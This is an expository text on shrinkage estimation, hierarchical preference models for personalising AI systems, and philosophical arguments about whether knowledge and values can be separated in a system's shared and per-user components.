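### Why a biased estimate can be more accurate

An estimate of 1.5 looks unfair to someone whose answers average 3, and it is biased. If that person's true value is 3, repeated estimates made this way from four observations will average 1.5, whereas the personal average is unbiased. But accepting this bias reduces the average squared error across the population. With four observations each, that error is 1 if the system relies on personal averages, 1 if it gives everybody the population mean, and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if it uses w = 0.5.

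That calculation assumed that people's true values come from a common population whose variance we know. In the 1950s, Charles Stein discovered that shrinkage can help without either assumption. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, explain the result with the average heights of people in the United States, Norway and Japan. If we estimate only one country's average, any method that is more accurate than the sample average for some true averages is less accurate for others. If we estimate all three together, some methods have a lower expected total squared error than the sample averages, whatever the true averages are. The proof requires independent, normally distributed measurements with the same known variance, though later work relaxed these conditions.

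Stein and Willard James published a simple estimator of this kind in 1961. Take k quantities, at least three, each with one measurement xᵢ whose noise variance is 1, and choose any starting guess mᵢ for each. The James-Stein estimate is

mᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (xᵢ − mᵢ), where S = Σ(xⱼ − mⱼ)²

The estimates move most of the way from the measurements to the guesses when the two are close, but hardly move when they are far apart, because S is then large. With separate estimates, the expected total error is k. With the James-Stein estimator, it is always lower than k, and it is 2 if every guess is right.

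Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, connect this to the shrinkage weight. If the true values come from a population with variance t around the guesses, then (k − 2)/S equals 1/(1 + t) on average, which is 1 − w when the noise variance is 1. So the estimator uses the spread of the measurements to determine how much to shrink. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it treats the population as a prior (what one expects of a person before seeing their data) and estimates that prior from the data.

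Statisticians were slow to adopt the method. At a meeting in 1972, John Tukey said that it would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris tested it on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. Using each player's early average as the prediction gave a total squared error of 17.56, on a scale that equalizes the noise between players. Shrinking those averages toward the overall average of the 18 players reduced the error to 5.01 and gave a closer prediction for 15 of them.

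One exception was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He had started the season at .400, shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, and he went on to hit .346. So they also tried limiting how far an estimate could move from the player's own record. One limit gave Clemente .334 and also reduced the total error, to about 4.5. A tighter limit gave him an even closer estimate, .351, but raised the total error to about 5.8.

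Stein's result holds even when the quantities are unrelated. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball players as a nineteenth quantity, and shrinkage still lowers the expected total error. But the estimates can be inconsistent. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, shrinkage toward the overall average of about 27% lowers that figure. If we instead record that 60% are domestic, shrinkage lowers that figure too, and the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. Partial pooling across users is better justified, because we can reasonably expect people's preferences to have something in common, and shrinkage helps most when the true values are close together.

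Vassend and colleagues argue that someone who wants a small error can reasonably accept some bias, because no method can be expected to hit the true value exactly with limited data. They are replying to statisticians who reject biased estimates because the aim is to find the true value. But they add that it matters whose error we want to keep small. They imagine a Ms. Multi-Tasker, who wants the lowest total error over several problems, and a Mr. One-at-a-Timer, who cares about each problem for its own sake. She should shrink her estimates and he should not, although they have the same evidence. A developer who judges a system by its average error across users is in Ms. Multi-Tasker's position, but each user has reason to care only about their own estimate. For someone whose true value is 3 in the numerical example, shrinkage after four observations raises the expected squared error from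 1 to 2.5. A later section covers what this means for minority users.

### The hierarchical logit model

Most preference data are choices, which can't be averaged in the same way as measurements. The hierarchical logit model therefore combines a population distribution with the logit choice model:

βᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

P(person i chooses a over b) = σ(βᵢ · (φ(a) − φ(b)))

Here φ(a) lists the features of option a, and βᵢ lists the weights that person i gives them. In the first line, each person's weights are a draw from a population with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, so we can write them as μ plus a personal deviation. The second line turns the weights into choices. Fitting the model means estimating μ, Σ and everyone's weights together.

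The diagonal of Σ holds the variance between people for each weight, which plays the role of t. The other entries are the covariances between weights, and they let the model estimate one preference from evidence about another. Suppose the weights on brevity and on plain language each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If the model learns that someone's weight on brevity is 1.5 above average, its best estimate of their weight on plain language is 1.2 above average, even if they have never compared two answers that differed in how plain the language was.

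For numerical ratings, the best estimate of a person's weights has the same form as before, with matrices in place of single numbers. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, write it as

(I − B) × (the person's own best fit) + B × μ, where B = (I + ΣXᵀX/s)⁻¹

X lists the features of the options the person has rated, and I is the identity matrix. With a single weight and n equally informative ratings, B reduces to 1 − w. The matrix form also accounts for which options the person has rated, because ratings of very different options carry more information than ratings of similar ones. When the data are choices rather than ratings, the formula holds only approximately, so researchers usually fit the model by simulation.

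Economists call the second line a mixed logit model when the weights vary from person to person, and an ordinary logit model when everyone has the same weights. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate as closely as one likes the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximize a utility that is partly hidden from the researcher. The researcher must be free to choose the features and the shape of the population distribution, so the proof does not cover a normal distribution over a few fixed features. If half of all patients valued partial relief at 0.6 and the other half at 0.8, a normal distribution fitted to them would peak at 0.7, a value no patient holds. The theorem also concerns only the choices that the weights produce, so it does not establish what lies behind the weights.

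Marketing researchers developed the method because they seldom have enough data on any one customer. In a typical study of hypothetical products, each person makes only ten to twenty choices, which is usually too few to estimate that person's preferences separately. Liu and Zhang trace the method to two 1996 papers. One, by Peter Lenk and colleagues, estimated individual preferences from such studies by pooling information across respondents. The other, by Peter Rossi and colleagues, did something similar with supermarket purchase records. The method, which marketers call hierarchical Bayes, has since become standard in commercial practice.

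### Moral weights from eight judgments

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used this model to infer people's moral priorities from their responses on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a child and two adults. Each session has 13 dilemmas. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people.

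Kim and colleagues first described each outcome by who would survive. The dilemmas use twenty kinds of character, along with circumstances such as whether someone is a passenger or is crossing on a red light. The researchers then converted these into 18 more abstract features, including "old", "female" and "doctor", so that a judgment about an elderly man would also help predict judgments about elderly women. The model predicts each judgment from these features and the respondent's weights, as in the formula above.

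The model draws each respondent's weights from the distribution of a group, such as a country. The group's mean represents its shared norms, and its covariance matrix describes how members differ and which priorities are correlated. Kim and colleagues expect, for instance, that a culture that values infants highly will also value pregnant women highly. As an illustration, they fitted the model to 99 people from Denmark and estimated a Danish average, a covariance matrix and each person's weights, which varied noticeably around the average.

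To test the model, the researchers took 10,000 people who had completed a session, fitted the model to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everyone the same weights, one on the original characters and the other on the abstract features. The third was fitted to each person separately. The researchers repeated the test with samples of 4 to 128 respondents, always treating each sample as one group.

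The hierarchical model predicted better than the alternatives, and its accuracy kept rising as the groups grew. Larger groups did not improve the separate fits, since each uses only one respondent's data. Eight yes-or-no judgments are very little evidence about 18 weights, so most of the hierarchical model's information about any individual must have come from the group. It also predicted better than the models with common weights, so the eight judgments were still informative about how a person differed from others.

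Response times gave the model some independent support. Kim and colleagues fitted it to judgments from 1,727 people in the United States. People tended to answer faster when the model gave one option a probability close to 1, and slower when it put the options near 50–50. The researchers suggest that a future version could also learn from response times, because a quick answer may indicate a large difference in utility between the options.

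Beliefs can affect a person's weights even in the Moral Machine, which is unusually well suited to reading weights as values because each dilemma states exactly who will die. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may choose to save a doctor partly because doctors are rare and contribute to society's welfare. Someone who thought doctors did less good would presumably give them a lower weight, and the model would record this factual belief as part of the person's moral principles.

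### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Partial pooling can also improve predictions without learning anything about what a person prefers. Participants in PRISM scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and some were much more generous than others. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this with per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage.

Raj first trained a single reward model on comparisons from all raters, and then used a straight line to convert its scores into each rater's own scale:

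rating = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ + noise

The offset βⱼ measures how generous rater j is. The slope αⱼ is how many points the rating rises when the reward rises by one unit. PEBS estimates both from the rater's own ratings, then uses the shrinkage weight to shrink each toward its population mean. It leaves the reward model unchanged.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings that the fit had not used. The root mean squared error was 25.52 points when all raters shared one correction, 23.73 when each rater had a separate fit, and 23.33 with PEBS, which adds shrinkage to the separate fits. PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the shared correction. More than four-fifths of that improvement came from fitting raters separately, and the rest came from shrinkage.

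The estimated variances help explain why shrinkage added so little. The noise variance was about 552 and the variance of the offsets was about 116, so in estimating a rater's offset, the population average had only about as much weight as five of that rater's own ratings. Every rater in the test had given at least six ratings, and some had given as many as 144. Most of the gain came from the offsets, meaning that the correction mainly captured who gives high marks. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and this kind of gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores at random.

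PEBS also can't change which answer a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as the rater's slope is positive. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1. For a rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50, the predicted ratings are 70 and 60. For a more generous rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 70, they are 80 and 75. Both raters are predicted to prefer the first answer. A negative slope would reverse the order, and one of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage. The share of preferences predicted correctly was 68.34% with either the common correction or PEBS.

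PEBS makes no difference to what users see if a system simply shows each of them the answer with the highest predicted rating. It matters when the system uses the size of the gap between predicted ratings, for example to estimate how likely someone is to choose one answer over another. Raj found that the logit model's average penalty on unseen choices fell by 5.7%, but the gain came from a minority of raters with unusual offsets, and the typical comparison hardly changed.

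Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference data and retrain two language models, and reports that their accuracy in predicting new users' choices rose by 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of this is due to PEBS. A correction that preserves each rater's order would give the same labels as the uncorrected reward model, so the benefit may come largely from the relabelling.

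The gain on PRISM depends on the test. It fell from 8.58% to 7.55% when Raj fitted the correction to each person's earlier ratings and predicted later ones, and to 5.88% when the test used whole conversations that the fit had not seen. On that last test, P-GenRM, a method that groups users around learned prototypes, gained more, at 8.13%. PEBS raised the error for 28.1% of raters. It was worse on average than the common correction with about three ratings per person, and better only with five or more. Separate fits needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common correction. When the variances are known, the theoretical weight can't do worse on average than either extreme, so PEBS probably did worse at three ratings because they are too few to estimate the quantities in the formula reliably.

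PEBS transferred well to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, reducing the error by 9.66%. It also improved results on both datasets with two other reward models. But it failed on MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale. The gain there was 0.5%, although a formula based on the estimated variances predicted about 18%. The method assumes that ratings vary continuously and roughly follow a bell curve, which describes five ordered categories poorly.

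PEBS also failed with some language models. HelpSteer2, the dataset Raj used for this test, doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if each were a person. With models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on that attribute by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but nearly tripled it for Llama-3-8B and more than doubled it for Yi-1.5-34B. This may be because the last two models gave almost the same score to every answer, and it is hard to estimate a slope when the reward barely varies. Training the same models on verbosity instead restored the gain on coherence but made predictions of verbosity worse. These results are a reason for caution about the reward model that PEBS depends on, but they are not direct evidence about differences between people.

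### Other methods as forms of shrinkage

Liu and Zhang argue that every method for estimating individual preferences from a few choices is a form of shrinkage. Each method pulls its estimates for individuals toward shared information, and the methods differ mainly in where they get that information.

| Method | Where the shared information comes from |
|---|---|
| Separate fits | Nowhere (the limiting case of no pooling) |
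| Latent classes | A few segments of similar people, estimated from the same data |
| Hierarchical Bayes | A population mean and covariance, estimated from the same data |
| Ridge regression | A common set of weights, with a penalty for departing from it |
| Tabular foundation models | Patterns learned from synthetic datasets before seeing any real choices |

We can check the equivalence between ridge regression and hierarchical Bayes for a single number. Suppose we choose the estimate v that minimizes n × (personal average − v)²/s + v²/t. The first term penalizes a poor fit to the person's data, and the second penalizes distance from the population mean of 0. The solution is the personal average multiplied by t/(t + s/n), the same shrinkage weight as before. A developer who adds such a penalty to each user's weights is therefore doing partial pooling.

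The systems in the previous section also fit this description. Barreto and colleagues use complete pooling to learn reward features and no pooling to fit a new user's weights. PAL's prototypes resemble latent classes, except that a user can belong partly to several of them.

Tabular foundation models are neural networks that make predictions from tables. Developers train them on millions of synthetic datasets, hiding some of the labels in each for the network to predict. The trained network can then predict the missing labels in a new, partly labelled table without further training. In effect, it adjusts general expectations about data to fit the labelled rows, much as hierarchical Bayes adjusts a population mean to fit a person's choices.

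Liu and Zhang compared the approaches on the yogurt purchases of 98 shoppers, who chose among four brands. They held out each shopper's last three purchases and tried to predict them. A logit model with the same weights for everyone got 47.6% right, and hierarchical Bayes got 74.5%. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, got at most 48.3% when it didn't know which purchases belonged to the same shopper. With a label for each shopper, its best version got 77.2%. Accuracy depended far more on knowing which shopper made each purchase than on the type of model.

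The results also varied with the length of each shopper's history. The table shows the percentage of purchases predicted correctly.

| Purchases per shopper | Shoppers | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62.4 | 57.0 |
| 11–20 | 33 | 68.7 | 79.8 |
| 21–40 | 21 | 88.9 | 93.7 |
| More than 40 | 13 | 94.9 | 92.3 |

Hierarchical Bayes did better than TabPFN for shoppers with short histories, whose predictions depend most on information about the population. TabPFN's prior came from synthetic data rather than from yogurt buyers. When Liu and Zhang further trained an earlier version of TabPFN on all the shoppers' purchases, its accuracy for the shortest histories rose from 52.7% to 64.5%, slightly above hierarchical Bayes. For the middle groups, they suspect that the normal distribution in hierarchical Bayes pulls unusual shoppers too far toward the mean. But two more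 flexible versions of hierarchical Bayes did no better, which is some evidence against that explanation.

These comparisons are tentative. Liu and Zhang tried 37 versions of TabPFN and featured the best one. The median per-shopper difference in accuracy was zero in every group. On their main measure, the probability a model gave to the brand actually chosen, five of the 98 shoppers accounted for about 91% of TabPFN's overall advantage.

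TabPFN was also 16 times faster, but its prior is implicit in the network's weights. With hierarchical Bayes, a developer can inspect the population mean and covariance and tell a user how far, and in which direction, the system has moved their estimate. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that a tabular foundation model doesn't provide this kind of explanation.

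## The case that knowledge and values cannot be cleanly divided

Reward features and partial pooling both attach a person's values to a list of outcomes or qualities, but somebody has to define the items on that list first. In the two-patient example, researchers must decide what counts as full health before they can report the treatment's success rate. The rate might be 0.7 if they count patients who recover but tire easily as fully healthy, and 0.6 if they don't. Whether tiredness rules out full health is partly a question of value. Sceptics about separation think that much ordinary description depends on similar judgments.

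### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish" thick, because people use them to both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing but convey little about what it is like. "Healthy" and "exploitation" are plausibly thick too. Someone who accuses an employer of exploitation is describing an unequal bargain and condemning it. Two people could agree about the wages, hours and workers' alternatives and still disagree about whether the word applies.

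The label "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, whose examples include "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". Williams describes these concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". The facts determine whether such a concept applies, so people who have learned it can often agree about a new case. When it does apply, that often gives somebody a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it.

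Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, similarly argues that the word "cruel" can both criticize and explain. A parent who hears that a child's teacher is very cruel doesn't need to be told that this is a criticism. A historian can also use the word to explain why a regime provoked rebellions.

The usual reply, which the philosopher R. M. Hare developed, is that a thick term has two parts, a description and an attitude toward whatever fits it. "Cruel" might mean "causes deep suffering", plus disapproval. If that were right, a developer could put the description in the shared component and each user's attitude in the user component.

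Putnam objects that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally being cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Applying the definition "causes unnecessary suffering" requires a view about which ends justify suffering.

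Our failure to find a definition doesn't prove that there isn't one. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) reconstructs a more general argument that John McDowell made in 1981. In it, an outsider observes how a community uses a moral word but doesn't try to understand why its members admire or condemn what they do. If the word had a purely descriptive core, the outsider could learn that core and predict how the members would apply the word to new cases. McDowell finds it implausible that the outsider could always do this.

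Neither McDowell nor Williams claims that only someone who shares the attitude could extend the term to new cases, though people sometimes read the argument that way. Williams allows that an "insightful observer" can anticipate how a community will use a concept without sharing its values, provided the observer can imagine what the concept is for. Hare replied that a hard-bitten person who didn't esteem kindness could still predict whom others would call kind. As Blomberg points out, McDowell had already granted this.

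Other replies to McDowell's argument are stronger. Simon Blackburn accepts that the things people call by a thick term may have no descriptive feature in common, but denies that people need one to use the term rationally. He thinks it is enough that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't point to any difference between them. Blomberg judges McDowell's argument "remarkably weak" because it relies on a contestable intuition about what the outsider could learn. But he puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare has to find a description for every thick concept, while McDowell needs only one exception.

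The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes an analysis by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka that separates description from evaluation in thick terms, even if McDowell is right about the outsider. On their account, calling a distribution "just" means calling it good because of some properties of how it shares things out, without specifying which properties. A person who knows only the description therefore can't tell which distributions are just. If "exploitation" works this way, the shared component can represent the kind of bargain at issue, but it can't contain a finished list of exploitative employers, and the user component can represent which features of a bargain the user considers wrong.

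The text a language model learns from is full of admiration and condemnation, so the model isn't McDowell's outsider. It is closer to Williams's observer, who can't assert in their own voice that a boy is "F" (some local thick term), but can report that he is what the locals call F. Similarly, a shared component could represent, as a fact about each group, how that group uses "cruel". It would then contain a lot of information about values without having to treat any of them as correct.

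Williams and Putnam disagree about how far the problem extends. Williams thinks that science, unlike ethics, could converge on a description of the world that depends as little as possible on anyone's perspective. Putnam replies that scientists also rely on values when they prefer simple and coherent theories, and that they can't check whether this preference leads to truth without relying on it. The Scientist AI, which gives more weight to shorter theories, would have the same preference built in. But every user could share that preference, so Putnam's point implies that a shared component isn't free of values, not that facts have to differ from one user to another.

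### When the world model changes

A value also needs something in the world model to refer to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If its designers give it quantum physics instead, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent then can't tell how good any state of the world is until it has translated its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

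The patients could face a small crisis of this kind if doctors discovered that "partial relief" covers two outcomes, one with less pain but no better mobility and another with better mobility but as much pain as before. B's rating of 0.8 doesn't settle how much B values either of them. The doctor would have to ask the patients more questions, which a new success rate wouldn't require. So the patients' values are independent of changes in the probabilities, but not of changes in the list of outcomes.

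De Blanc proposes translating the goal automatically. For each state s of the new model, the method finds a probability distribution φ over the states of the old one, then averages the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state, given s) × U_old(old state)

It chooses φ and a translation in the other direction so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible, in both the results of actions and the agent's observations.

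De Blanc tested this translation on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and learns that the corridor has five squares instead of four. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct. But if it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the fourth of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although nobody had decided that any square was half as good as the best.

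De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. An alternative is to define the goal in terms of what the agent senses, such as a reward signal. This avoids the need to translate the goal when the model changes, since the possible inputs stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal is a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

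User weights on learned features have the same problem when a developer retrains the features, because each weight then multiplies something different. Instead of translating the old weights, the developer can keep the user's original comparisons and fit new weights to them. This works if the comparisons still cover what matters under the new model, but B's do not, because B has never had to choose between less pain and better mobility. A defender of separation can fairly reply that such deep revisions are rare and that the division holds from one revision to the next. Still, a system that keeps learning would need a way to detect when it has to ask its users again.

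### How much evidence is enough

Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so somebody has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on values. We require much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug would be far worse. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as scientists. Henschen traces the argument's usual name in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* to Carl Hempel, who called the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

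Expected utility makes the dependence explicit. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain of b if the claim is true and a loss of c if it is false, while doing nothing brings neither. If the claim has probability p, acting on it is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (b + c)

The claim needs a probability above 0.9 if the loss would be 9 times the gain, and above 0.999 if the loss would be 999 times the gain.

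Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, uses this kind of reasoning against Rudner. In his example, tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. A probability of 0.99, for example, would meet the lower of the two thresholds above but not the higher one. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so there is no single right threshold for accepting it. Jeffrey therefore suggests that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, which keeps probabilities separate from values as in the two-patient example, though he doesn't present this as fully satisfactory.

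Rudner anticipated this reply. He argues that anyone who reports that a hypothesis has probability p accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is p. This isn't convincing as it stands, because people can have a degree of confidence in something without first accepting a claim about how confident they should be. But anyone who publishes a figure has to decide which studies to trust and when to stop checking, and the consequences of a mistake can reasonably affect both decisions. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

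Chatbots are in a similar position, since people who ask whether they can take two medicines together usually want a yes or a no. A system could partly follow Jeffrey by using the shared component to estimate the probability that the combination is safe, then applying the user's own threshold. It would then assure one user that the combination is safe and decline to assure another, on the same evidence. To avoid giving them different impressions of the facts, it would also have to tell both users the probability.

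Values also affect which facts are worth mentioning. Rudner discusses an older argument that scientists make value judgments when they choose which problems to study, and the standard reply that this choice comes before the science and isn't part of it. That reply applies better to scientific research than to a chatbot, because the user chooses the question but the system chooses which of many true statements to include, and that choice is part of the answer.

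A defender of separation can propose a rule that the system should mention a fact if it could change the user's decision. The system can apply this rule by combining shared probabilities with the user's values. But if it has misjudged those values, it may leave out the fact that would have revealed the mistake. This is a good reason to combine the rule with a fixed core of facts for everyone, like the "factual floor" that Yousefi and colleagues proposed for advice on quitting smoking.

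### Are preferences too thin to represent values?

The arguments so far have been that what looks like knowledge often contains values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) questions the values side of the division, arguing that utility functions and preference orderings are too thin to represent what people value, whether the aim is to align AI systems or the institutions around them.

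A ranking mixes values with everything else that affects choice. Someone who puts their career before their relationships gets the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to exclude requires a view about what is good for people, which the ranking can't supply.

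A ranking also leaves out reasons. A person may value health to be there for their children, or honesty because it makes trust possible, and those reasons affect what they would want in a new situation. Edelman and colleagues don't think plain text solves the problem. If developers instruct a model to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

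The proposed "thick models of value" impose a structure on what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. A developer could admit only criteria that are part of living well, not means to it, such as acquiring wealth. A developer could also require that a value be grounded in real situations and practices, hold up from several points of view, or improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting an omission.

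Their main example is a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, citing the Bible. When they reflected on what mattered to them in that choice, they mentioned things like giving her a chance to talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its output fair, even if their own value had not won.

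This is evidence that people accept the procedure. It doesn't show that the resulting values would lead to better answers, and the method didn't include using them to produce answers. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. A defender of utility functions could reply that a detailed enough list of outcomes would capture the missing distinctions. Edelman and colleagues answer that representing reasons this way would take an impractically large number of states, so the disagreement is partly about what is feasible.

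Thick models would represent people more fully but separate knowledge from values less cleanly. For example, a thick model of a user might include the belief that honesty makes trust possible, which is a claim about how the world works. If that claim turned out to be false in some setting, the user component would need correcting. A developer could instead store the claim in the shared component and have the user's value refer to it, but the value would then depend on that part of the world model in the way de Blanc describes.

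### Is this neighbourhood safe?

Suppose that two users, C and D, ask a chatbot whether a certain neighbourhood is safe. Both are thinking of renting there, and both would walk home from the station at eleven every night, so they differ only in what they value. The system estimates that a person who makes that walk has a 0.5% chance of being robbed in a year, twice the figure for the city as a whole. It is 90% confident that the true figure is below 1%. (All the numbers are invented.)

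C considers a risk below 1% acceptable, while D wants it to be below 0.2%. The system can tell C that the neighbourhood is safe and D that it isn't, and be right both times. The two-part analysis suits "safe" better than "cruel", because "safe" can be read as "carrying a risk of harm below the level this person accepts". If D had accepted the same 1% limit but wanted 95% confidence before relying on the answer, the system still couldn't have assured D that the neighbourhood was safe, this time because of inductive risk.

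| Part of the answer | In this case | Should it differ between C and D? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A 0.5% chance of robbery in a year, and 90% confidence that it is below 1% | No |
| Threshold | How low the risk must be to count as safe, and how confident the system must be to call it safe | Yes, as long as both users also get the figures |
| Choice of emphasis | Whether to start with robberies, the comparison with the city or road accidents | The order can differ, but both should get the same core facts |
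| Value | How much extra rent each would pay for a lower risk | Yes |

The first row also contains a value judgment, because the estimate counts only robberies. If it included harassment, the figure might be 5%, and whether harassment belongs in a measure of safety depends on how much it matters. The system could report the two rates separately and let each user weigh them. This is often the best way to handle a thick term, but it doesn't remove every value judgment, because "harassment" is itself thick and somebody has to decide which incidents it covers before the system can report a rate.

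Other people have done much of this sorting before C or D asks anything. Legislators and police forces define the categories of crime, and developers choose the data, the features and the facts that every answer must include. Rudner thought science could become more objective by being precise about its value judgments, and the same advice applies here. Developers could publish their definitions, have the system show what each figure counts, and let users ask for a different count. Where everyone has to use the same definition, a public process like the moral graph would be a more legitimate way to choose it than a company's own decision, though some users would still disagree with the result.

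Knowledge and values can still be largely separated. Once the outcomes and their definitions are fixed, the system can give C and D the same probabilities and let their thresholds and trade-offs differ, as the doctor did with the two patients. But the shared component will contain values, because its categories reflect somebody's view of what matters, and developers may have to redraw them as knowledge or concerns change. If D cares about harassment and the system has no category for it, adjusting D's weights can't make the system account for it.

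## Can choices reveal what a person values apart from what they believe?

Researchers who fit weights to a user's recorded choices usually interpret those weights as what the user wants. Sceptics reply that the weights also reflect the user's beliefs.

Suppose a third patient, C, has to choose between the same treatment and drug as A and B. C rates partial relief at 0.6, as A does, but believes that the treatment works only half the time. For C, the treatment is therefore worth 0.5 and the drug 0.6, so C chooses the drug, as B does. Even if B and C faced this choice a thousand times, the logit choice model would predict the same mixture of answers from each, because both prefer the drug by 0.1 (for B, the drug is worth 0.8 and the treatment 0.7).

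A system that knew the true success rate, 0.7, and assumed that C knew it too would conclude that C rates partial relief at 0.8. It would then recommend the drug, even though C would want the treatment if C learned the true rate. C would have no reason to complain, since the advice matches C's own choice.

We could tell B and C apart by offering them gambles with stated odds. C would give up partial relief for a 70% chance of full health, and B would not. But people who rate chatbot answers seldom see odds. Savage's theorem separates beliefs from values without stated odds, but it relies on an assumption that no choice can test.

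### When an outcome is worth more in one state than in another

Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if they fall ill next year and one that pays $100 if they stay well. Savage's method gives illness a probability of 0.5. But the person might think the chance of illness is 1/3 and expect money to be twice as useful to them if they were ill. The tickets would still be equally attractive, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

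We can get from the first description to the second by doubling the utility of every outcome in the illness state and halving that state's probability. The probabilities are then 0.25 and 0.5, and dividing both by their sum gives 1/3 and 2/3. This multiplies the expected utility of every act by 4/3, so the person's ranking of acts stays the same. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general formula. For any positive, bounded function γ of the state, the same choices fit

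new utility of x in state s = u(x) / γ(s)

new probability of s = p(s) × γ(s) / E(γ)

where E(γ) is the average of γ under the original probabilities. In the example, γ is 1/2 for illness and 1 for health.

Savage's axioms require people to rank outcomes the same way in every state, but doubling all the utilities in one state doesn't change the ranking there. The probabilities are unique only if we also assume that each outcome is worth the same amount in every state. Karni calls this assumption a convention, because no pattern of choices in Savage's framework could refute it. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) gives a short proof of how far this problem, known as state-dependent utility, extends. If we replace a person's probabilities p with any others, q, that are positive in every state, and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s), every product of probability and utility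 stays the same, so the predicted choices do too. We could therefore describe everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs, for instance that all states are equally likely, and attribute every difference between them to utility.

Values are less affected. Baccelli points out that within every state that affects the person's choices, the rescaling preserves the order of outcomes and the order of the differences between them. Choices can therefore show how somebody ranks full health, partial relief and disability, but not whether money matters more to them when they are ill. That is also a question about values, and an insurer or a financial adviser would need the answer.

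The two descriptions of the ticket holder also give different predictions once the person learns the facts. Suppose a doctor convinces them that their chance of illness is 10%. If money is equally useful to them in both states, a ticket paying $100 in illness is worth as much as one paying about $11 in health. If money is twice as useful in illness, the second ticket would have to pay about $22 to match the first. These figures assume that utility is proportional to money for such small sums. A system that chose the wrong description could fit all of a person's past choices and still mispredict how they would respond to news.

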